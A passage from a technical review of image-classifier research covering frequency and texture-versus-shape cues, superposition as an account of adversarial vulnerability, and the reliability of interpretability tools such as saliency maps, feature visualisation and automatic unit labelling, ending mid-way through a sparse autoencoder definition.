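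Nobody knows the useful directions for photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used frequencies instead. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far from them along high ones. For CIFAR-10, the distance varied less across frequencies.

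To test whether this pattern came from the architecture rather than the images, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The swapped images look meaningless to a person but contain the same information. For MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, though not exactly. Since only the data had changed, this is strong evidence that the cues in the data determine where the boundary is close.

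In another experiment, the researchers removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a quarter of all frequencies. A network trained on these filtered images had a boundary much farther from the images along the missing frequencies. It classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, about 3 percentage points fewer than a network trained on the original images. The network trained on the originals classified only 27.45% of the filtered test images correctly. Its boundary was close to the images along the high frequencies, so removing fine detail moved many of them across it.

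After a few more epochs of training on filtered images, an existing network's boundary also moved farther from the images in high-frequency directions. The boundary therefore stays near an image only while the training images still contain the cues that support it.

Small changes to the training data can also switch a network from one cue to another. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created artificial data with two cues. One was a narrow gap that a flat boundary could pass through. The other was a set of alternating stripes, which required a complicated boundary but allowed it to stay 5 units from every point. When the parameter that set the gap's width was below 0.2, the network used the stripes. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the gap, even though that boundary was much closer to the points. The theorem about linear classifiers might suggest that it would learn the most distant boundary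 instead.

Adversarial training makes use of this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations consisted mostly of low frequencies, but the distance to the boundary grew most along high frequencies. Although the perturbations were small, training on them made the network stop using some of its fine-detail cues.

Frequencies are only a convenient set of directions. A nearby boundary in one frequency band shows that the network uses some pattern in that band, but not which pattern it is or whether a person would recognise it.

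### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified that image as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. Across the whole set, convolutional networks tended to choose the class that matched the texture, while people tended to choose the one that matched the shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, whose original textures the researchers had replaced, learned to rely on shape instead, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

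The test contains 1,280 such images in 16 classes. Its shape score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise three parts of the design:

- The texture also brought in colours and pieces of outline from its source image.
- It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture's class.
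- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the criticism about backgrounds. Removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. The score therefore depends on both the network and how much of the image the texture covers.

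Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to using a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes instead of only the 16 in the test, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so most of their answers matched neither. People found the images difficult too. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about the textures was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

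Kim and colleagues built a new test from 20 classes, half of them easy to recognise by shape and half by texture. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old one. But the new score depends on which classes the researchers chose, and it measures how well a network recognises each cue separately, not which cue the network would follow if the two disagreed.

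### Removing one cue at a time

A network might rely on texture when it conflicts with shape and still need shape to classify ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

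Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then chose a category from a written list. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
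| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training raised the 28% to 62% without changing the architecture, which suggests that training causes much of the weakness. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, came closest to the human results.

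Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. These tests alter the whole image, so they wouldn't reveal that a medical classifier had learned a small unrelated cue, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. Some modern training methods also hide or rearrange parts of images, which may prepare networks for shuffled pictures. The human results come from only 20 people, who saw each image very briefly. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder images.

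The alterations were also not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling may therefore have reduced accuracy more partly because it was the more destructive alteration.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements that didn't come from any of the tested networks, and used these to calculate how much each alteration reduced differences between categories relative to differences within them. They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at settings where this reduction was similar. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from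 warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

This doesn't settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues changed both the alterations and how they compared them. Even before they matched the strengths of the alterations, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. The reversal may therefore come largely from replacing the shuffle with a warp and the edge-preserving filter with a blur. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the accuracy loss that they attribute to lost texture may come from degraded shape.

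## Experiments on features that share directions inside the network

One explanation of why small perturbations change a classifier's answer is that the classifier relies on fragile cues in the training images. Another is that features interfere with each other inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition), but then the features' directions overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their combined effect on another feature is large. Experiments on very small networks show that this attack works, but the evidence from real image classifiers is less direct.

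### How features interfere

Suppose a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is:

**h** = Σᵢ aᵢ**v**ᵢ

Here **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's activation. A later layer can read out feature j by taking the dot product of **h** with **v**ⱼ. Because **v**ⱼ · **v**ⱼ = 1, the result is

**v**ⱼ · **h** = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ)

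where the sum runs over all features except j. This sum is the interference. Every other active feature contributes to it in proportion to the overlap between its direction and **v**ⱼ. If all the directions are at right angles, the interference is zero, but a layer with n dimensions has room for only n such directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in two dimensions, 120° apart. The directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the same as the class means in the three-class collapsed network. Each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The table shows the result when a later layer reads out all three features and a ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

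| Active features (each at 1) | Activations | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes all the interference and the readings are exactly right. With two, both readings are half what they should be. With all three, the activations are the same as if no feature were active, so every later layer produces the same output in both cases.

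These errors matter little if features are sparse, meaning each is active on few images. Suppose each of the three features is active on 5% of images, independently of the others. Two or more are then active on the same image 0.7% of the time. If each were active on half of the images, this would happen 50% of the time. Sparsity is a plausible assumption for photographs, since most parts of most pictures contain no dog's head and no curve of a particular shape.

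Superposition also depends on the non-linear step. In another example from the survey, two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are active, which gives a total expected squared error of 2p². Representing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an error of p. Sharing is better when p is below 0.5, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A purely linear readout of the shared dimension can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

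### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Superposition makes such units unavoidable, because a layer with more features than units can't have a separate unit for each feature. In the 120° example, the first unit's activation rises with the first feature and falls with the other two.

But a network can have polysemantic units without superposition. If two features each have their own unit and both directions are rotated by 45°, both units respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe networks with room for every feature in which several features started out on one unit because of the random starting weights and stayed there through training. Researchers haven't measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a real network.

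### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition. Their network receives a list of feature values **x**, compresses it into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

**h** = W**x**

**x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and its transpose is used to reconstruct the features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as more important.

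With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At a sparsity of 80%, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

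Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart and have an overlap of 0.31. This overlap causes positive interference, which the ReLU alone doesn't remove. The network learns a negative bias that cancels small positive readings. It also learns longer weight vectors to compensate for what the bias subtracts from the active feature. The bias works as long as the interference stays small.

The network also tended to assign two features perpendicular directions if they occurred together and opposite directions if they never did. In an image classifier, fur and ears might therefore interfere less with each other than either would with windows.

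Elhage and colleagues observed polysemantic units form in a variant with ReLU units in the hidden layer. They gave the network ten features and five units. When each feature was active at least half the time, every unit represented one feature. When each was active only 5% to 8% of the time, the network represented eight features and all five units were polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues then perturbed the inputs by up to 10% of their average length. Vulnerability to these perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers caution that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks, and they hesitate to say how far superposition explains adversarial perturbations in practice.

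### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. A simplified calculation shows why the overlap might be harmful. If 100 directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions, their overlaps have a typical size of 0.2. Without overlap, changing the feature values by a total length of 0.1 can change the reading of one feature by at most 0.1. With these overlaps, the same total change can change the reading by 0.1 × √(100/20) ≈ 0.22. To do this, an attacker changes the target feature by 0.045 and each of the other 99 by about 0.009. This calculation leaves out the ReLU and the bias, which protect the network on ordinary inputs but not when many small contributions add up.

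Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and measured how much a perturbation could increase the reconstruction error. More superposition generally brought more vulnerability. The researchers did not expect the clear dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. In that arrangement each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't combine many small contributions, which may explain the dip.

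Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so the networks were not all tested on the same kind of data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make their result an underestimate, because sparser inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for an attack to work through.

The researchers also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to perturbations. Many were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number.

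### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Researchers can't directly count the features in a real image classifier because nobody knows the full list. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They trained the autoencoders on four versions of an ImageNet ResNet-18, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against perturbations of different sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of directions per input.

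Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition, because an autoencoder has more to reconstruct when a layer holds more features. They say they can think of no other explanation, but adversarial training makes a network ignore some fine detail in images. Its activations may therefore vary in simpler ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

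The researchers also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active on each image. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 for images perturbed by a strong, multi-step attack. This fits the idea that attacks activate many features at once. But a weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also use extra directions because perturbed activations are unfamiliar.

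In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues used a different measure and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They calculated each autoencoder direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four directions with equal shares count as four features, while four with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 count as only about 1.2. In toy models, where the true arrangement is known, the measure correlated with the amount of superposition at 0.94.

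Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features but the deeper layers gained many. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect adversarial training to reduce superposition everywhere.

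The two ResNet-18 results can both be true, because the networks were trained on different datasets and evaluated with different measures. Reconstruction error depends on how well an autoencoder fits the activations, while the effective number also depends on how evenly the autoencoder uses its directions. Neither measures the overlap between the network's own features, so these results don't establish whether robust classifiers have less superposition.

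### Predicting the perturbation from the geometry

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied the final layer, where each class has a known weight vector, so they didn't need to discover the features. If there are more classes than dimensions, these vectors can't all be at right angles to one another.

Their simplest network has no non-linear steps. It maps an input **x** to activations **h** = E**x**, where E is a matrix of weights, and computes the score of class k as **w**ₖ · **h**. A perturbation **δ** changes the difference between the scores of classes k and j by

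(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ) · E**δ** = **δ** · Eᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

For a perturbation **δ** of fixed length, this is largest when **δ** points in the direction Eᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ). The vector **w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and Eᵀ maps it back to the input.

An attack that raises one class's score over another's can also change the input for an unrelated third class. Suppose a network has three classes and two-dimensional activations. The input has one value per class, and the network multiplies each value by that class's weight vector and adds the results to get the activations. The first two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker moves the activations in the direction (−1, 1) to raise the second class's score over the first. If the third vector is (0.71, 0.71), it is perpendicular to this direction, and the best attack changes the three inputs in the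 proportions −1, 1 and 0. If the third vector is (0.71, −0.71), the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41, so the attacker changes the third class's input the most.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial task. The input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum, so the true class of a perturbed input is always known. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient search closely matched the predicted direction, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a cosine of about zero with the predicted direction. Adding a ReLU and biases after the final layer did not change the last two averages for gradient-search perturbations.

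This close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula holds for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap, and a gradient search in such a network will find a direction close to the best one. The match shows that the geometry determines which perturbation works best, but not that small perturbations work because features overlap.

The comparisons between networks with different amounts of overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the predicted class but not the true class. The table shows accuracy after perturbations of length 0.2.

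| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone can't explain the decline, since accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class vector at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

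### Why perturbations transfer between networks

The formula may also explain why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. Rotating all the directions inside a network doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best perturbation either. Two networks whose features overlap in the same pattern should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the training inputs constrained this pattern. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were active in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When classes next to each other in a circular order tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

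### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers from scratch and inserted a narrow layer, the bottleneck, just before the final one. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a two-dimensional bottleneck forces the class vectors to overlap heavily, while ten dimensions are enough to avoid this.

For each successful attack, the experiment compared how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score up or down with the prediction from the final layer's geometry. The prediction for class c is **w**_c · (**w**ₜ − **w**ₛ), where s is the original class and t is the attacker's class. The comparison left out s and t because their scores have to move in the predicted directions for the attack to succeed. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the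 score for "horse", as predicted.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Overlap is the average absolute value of the cosine between two class vectors. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
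| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation was strongest where the overlap was greatest. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer networks showed the same trend, as did the transformer on CIFAR-100. For that transformer, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the bottleneck widened from 20 to 100 dimensions.

This trend is partly a result of the design. All class scores depend on the same few activations, so a perturbation that moves those activations towards one class must also change the other scores. With only two dimensions, the activations have few ways to move towards the attacker's class, so the effects on the other classes are almost bound to match the prediction. The correlation shows how overlap spreads an attack's effects, but not whether overlap makes the attack possible.

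Accuracy on adversarially perturbed images hardly changed as the bottleneck widened. The network with a ten-dimensional bottleneck had little overlap between class vectors, about as much as in the collapsed arrangement for ten classes, but it classified only 13.8% of perturbed images correctly. That was 15% of its accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 20% for the network with a two-dimensional bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, so adversarial vulnerability is not simply a sign of too little capacity. But reducing the overlap in the final layer did not make these networks robust to adversarial perturbations. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, which this experiment did not measure.

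Ordinary classifiers have no such bottleneck, but training can produce a similar effect. In transformers with 384 dimensions before the final layer, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. Increasing the weight decay reduced that number to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

In transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck, the class vectors were almost evenly spaced, but their order differed from run to run. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had consistently placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. If attacks transfer because networks share the same geometry, they should transfer less well between the pretrained networks.

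### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. The artificial task supports the claim that it is sufficient, at least for small networks with a tight bottleneck. The fragile network that Vardi and colleagues constructed is a clear example of vulnerability without superposition. Each of its hidden units responds to a single pixel, so no two features share a direction, yet small contributions from many units still add up in the output.

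An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the image. In a real classifier, that weakness may be interference in some layers or for some images, and something else in other cases. Showing that a weakness exists therefore doesn't show how often attacks depend on it.

### Overlapping features and invisible cues

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial perturbations to cues that predict the class but that people can't see. On the superposition account, a perturbation can work by activating features that overlap with the class in direction but have no real connection with it. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others, in which case fragility would depend on the network as well as the images.

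The experiment with labels that look wrong is easier to explain with cues, because networks trained on the perturbed images could classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features. But if a perturbation towards "deer" only activated unrelated features, a new network would learn to associate those features with deer, which wouldn't help it recognise a real deer. The formula for the best perturbation allows for a mixture of cues and interference, since it raises the input for the attacker's class and also changes the inputs for unrelated classes.

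Interference may better explain perturbations that fool one network but not its copies. Crawford and colleagues found many of these among very small perturbations. They would arise if the networks' features overlapped in different ways, as in the artificial task where only 5% of attacks transferred. No one has yet tested whether the perturbations Crawford and colleagues found depend on overlap.

Both accounts can therefore be true of the same network, and a toy-model study suggests a link between them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks represent fewer features than ordinary ones, and that the features they drop are non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Fewer features in the same space require less superposition. Another reading of Gorton and Lewis's result is therefore that adversarial training makes a network robust by removing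 fragile features, and that the reduction in superposition is partly a side effect.

To separate the two effects in a real classifier, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features throughout the network while keeping the features. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, and the bottleneck experiments changed the overlap only in the final layer.

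## What inspection tools show and where they fail

The tools researchers have built for finding features in real image classifiers can help answer three questions: whether a description fits a feature, whether the feature affects the classifier's decision, and whether the listed features account for the whole decision. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a unit may respond only to curves yet have almost no influence on whether the network labels an image "cat" or "dog".

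### Heatmaps

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by its importance for a chosen class. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class's logit, which is how fast the logit changes with each pixel value. If the logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient heatmap is (w₁, w₂) for every image.

The gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose a logit equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. When the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is zero, although setting the pixel to 0 would lower the logit by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually black, to the actual image, then multiplying each pixel's average by the difference in its value between the two images. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second, so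 the pixel's importance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The importance values for all pixels add up to the difference in logit between the image and the baseline.

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. GradCAM makes a coarse map of important regions from the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the logit over each channel, sums the channels' activation maps weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps to add fine detail.

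If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new images, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

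Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of an Inception v3 network had random weights, but the signs of the values changed almost immediately. Someone who judged the heatmap by eye could easily have mistaken it for an explanation.

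The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the image is visible in the heatmap even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the heatmap looks like a line drawing even if the network is untrained. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

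*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the original test depends on the images used. Its modified test used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still depend on the network on other tasks.

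Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on an aircraft's wing could mean the classifier used the wing's shape or the airline's markings. In medical images, heatmaps can also miss a shortcut that the classifier uses, as a later section describes. Integrated gradients accounts for the whole logit by dividing it among pixels, but this does not identify the cues those pixels form.

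### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit responds to. The usual method, activation maximisation, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Researchers usually add constraints that make the result look more natural.

*Curve Detectors* (2020), an online article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, examines ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each unit's visualisation shows a curve at a particular angle, and together these angles cover nearly the full circle.

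A visualisation shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so the researchers also studied one unit's weaker responses. The unit was active in 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by whether they contained a curve at the angle the unit responds to. The strongest activations came from clear curves. Many of those images showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks instead. The researchers traced the activation back to the previous layer and found that the curves in the images caused it.

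Weak activations were much more common and harder to interpret. When activations were weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to misfires and labelling errors, since many images labelled as having no curve contained a faint one. Simple computer-drawn curves raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and changing their colour made little difference. But even this well-studied unit is fragile, because barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

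In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and angles. This is strong evidence that "curve detector" is a good description of the units, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to any class. Curves are an unusually easy case, because a program can draw them in every variation and the units are only a few layers from the pixels.

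### A check and a theorem on visualisations

If a visualisation made for the class "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* for the class units in the last layer of InceptionV1. In each earlier layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by the visualisation and those produced by photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

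The visualisations scored about zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a cat visualisation resembled a cat photograph no more than a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a visualisation needn't share a photograph's colours and edges, but the mismatch extended to layers thought to respond to parts of objects. The check covers one network's final layer, so it is weaker evidence about early units such as the curve detectors.

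Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations no longer reflect how it responds to photographs.

Their theorem limits what we could learn from even a perfect visualisation. It treats a unit as a function from images to activations, and assumes that we know the images with the highest and lowest activations and both values. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee anything better, because there is always another network with exactly the same visualisations for which the method's prediction on some image is wrong by at least half the range. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

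Suppose an image has one pixel, and the unit's activation is 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. The activation might rise steadily between the two, or it might stay at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.99 and then rise sharply to 1. At a pixel value of 0.9, the activation is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the visualisations are identical. If we knew the function was a straight line, we could predict the activation exactly. With two or more pixels, even knowing that the function is linear isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction.

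This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people about the units that training produces. It also assumes that people have only the two extreme images to go on, whereas Cammarata and colleagues had hundreds of labelled photographs and drawn curves. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

### Labelling units automatically

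Studying one unit in this much detail is slow, and a network may have thousands. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the work in *Network Dissection*, using images in which people had marked more than 1,000 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and highlights the pixels above that level. It then compares them with the pixels marked for each concept:

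score = pixels both highlighted and marked / pixels either highlighted or marked

The totals cover the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels and 80 pixels are in both sets, the score is 80/1,920 ≈ 0.042. The unit can then count as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it highlights don't show a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks compare with one another.

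Network Dissection automatically labels units in a network with the concepts that best match their activity. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, human raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The method can't label a concept missing from its collection of annotated images. It also keeps only the best label for each unit, so it misses any other concepts that a polysemantic unit responds to.

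If concepts were spread evenly over all directions in the activations, single units would be no easier to label than random mixtures of units. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of that AlexNet layer, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. The rotation doesn't affect classification, because the next layer can undo it. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual units, even though accuracy didn't require it.

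*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that doesn't need marked images. It collects the images that activate a unit most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops them to the relevant part. A second network such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit. A user can then type "stripes" and find the units whose vectors are closest to the vector for that word.

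Averaging the CLIP vectors of a unit's crops can hide the fact that the unit is polysemantic. Suppose half of the crops show dogs and half show windows, and CLIP gives the two groups vectors at right angles. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, so the unit could receive either label. Dreyer and colleagues therefore compute separate measures of how clear and how polysemantic each unit is. The labels also depend on what CLIP can recognise, and they are based only on a unit's strongest responses.

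SemanticLens separately scores how much each unit contributes to a particular prediction. It also sorts units into those that match expected concepts, those that match known spurious ones and those that match neither. In a melanoma classifier, for example, it can check for the signs that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border. The units that match neither are useful to identify because a test limited to expected concepts would miss an unexpected one.

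### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, as the previous section described, labelling single units will miss many of them. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions. It computes a long list of feature activations **a** from a layer's activations **h**, and then tries to rebuild **h** from them:

**a** = ReLU(W**h** + **b**)

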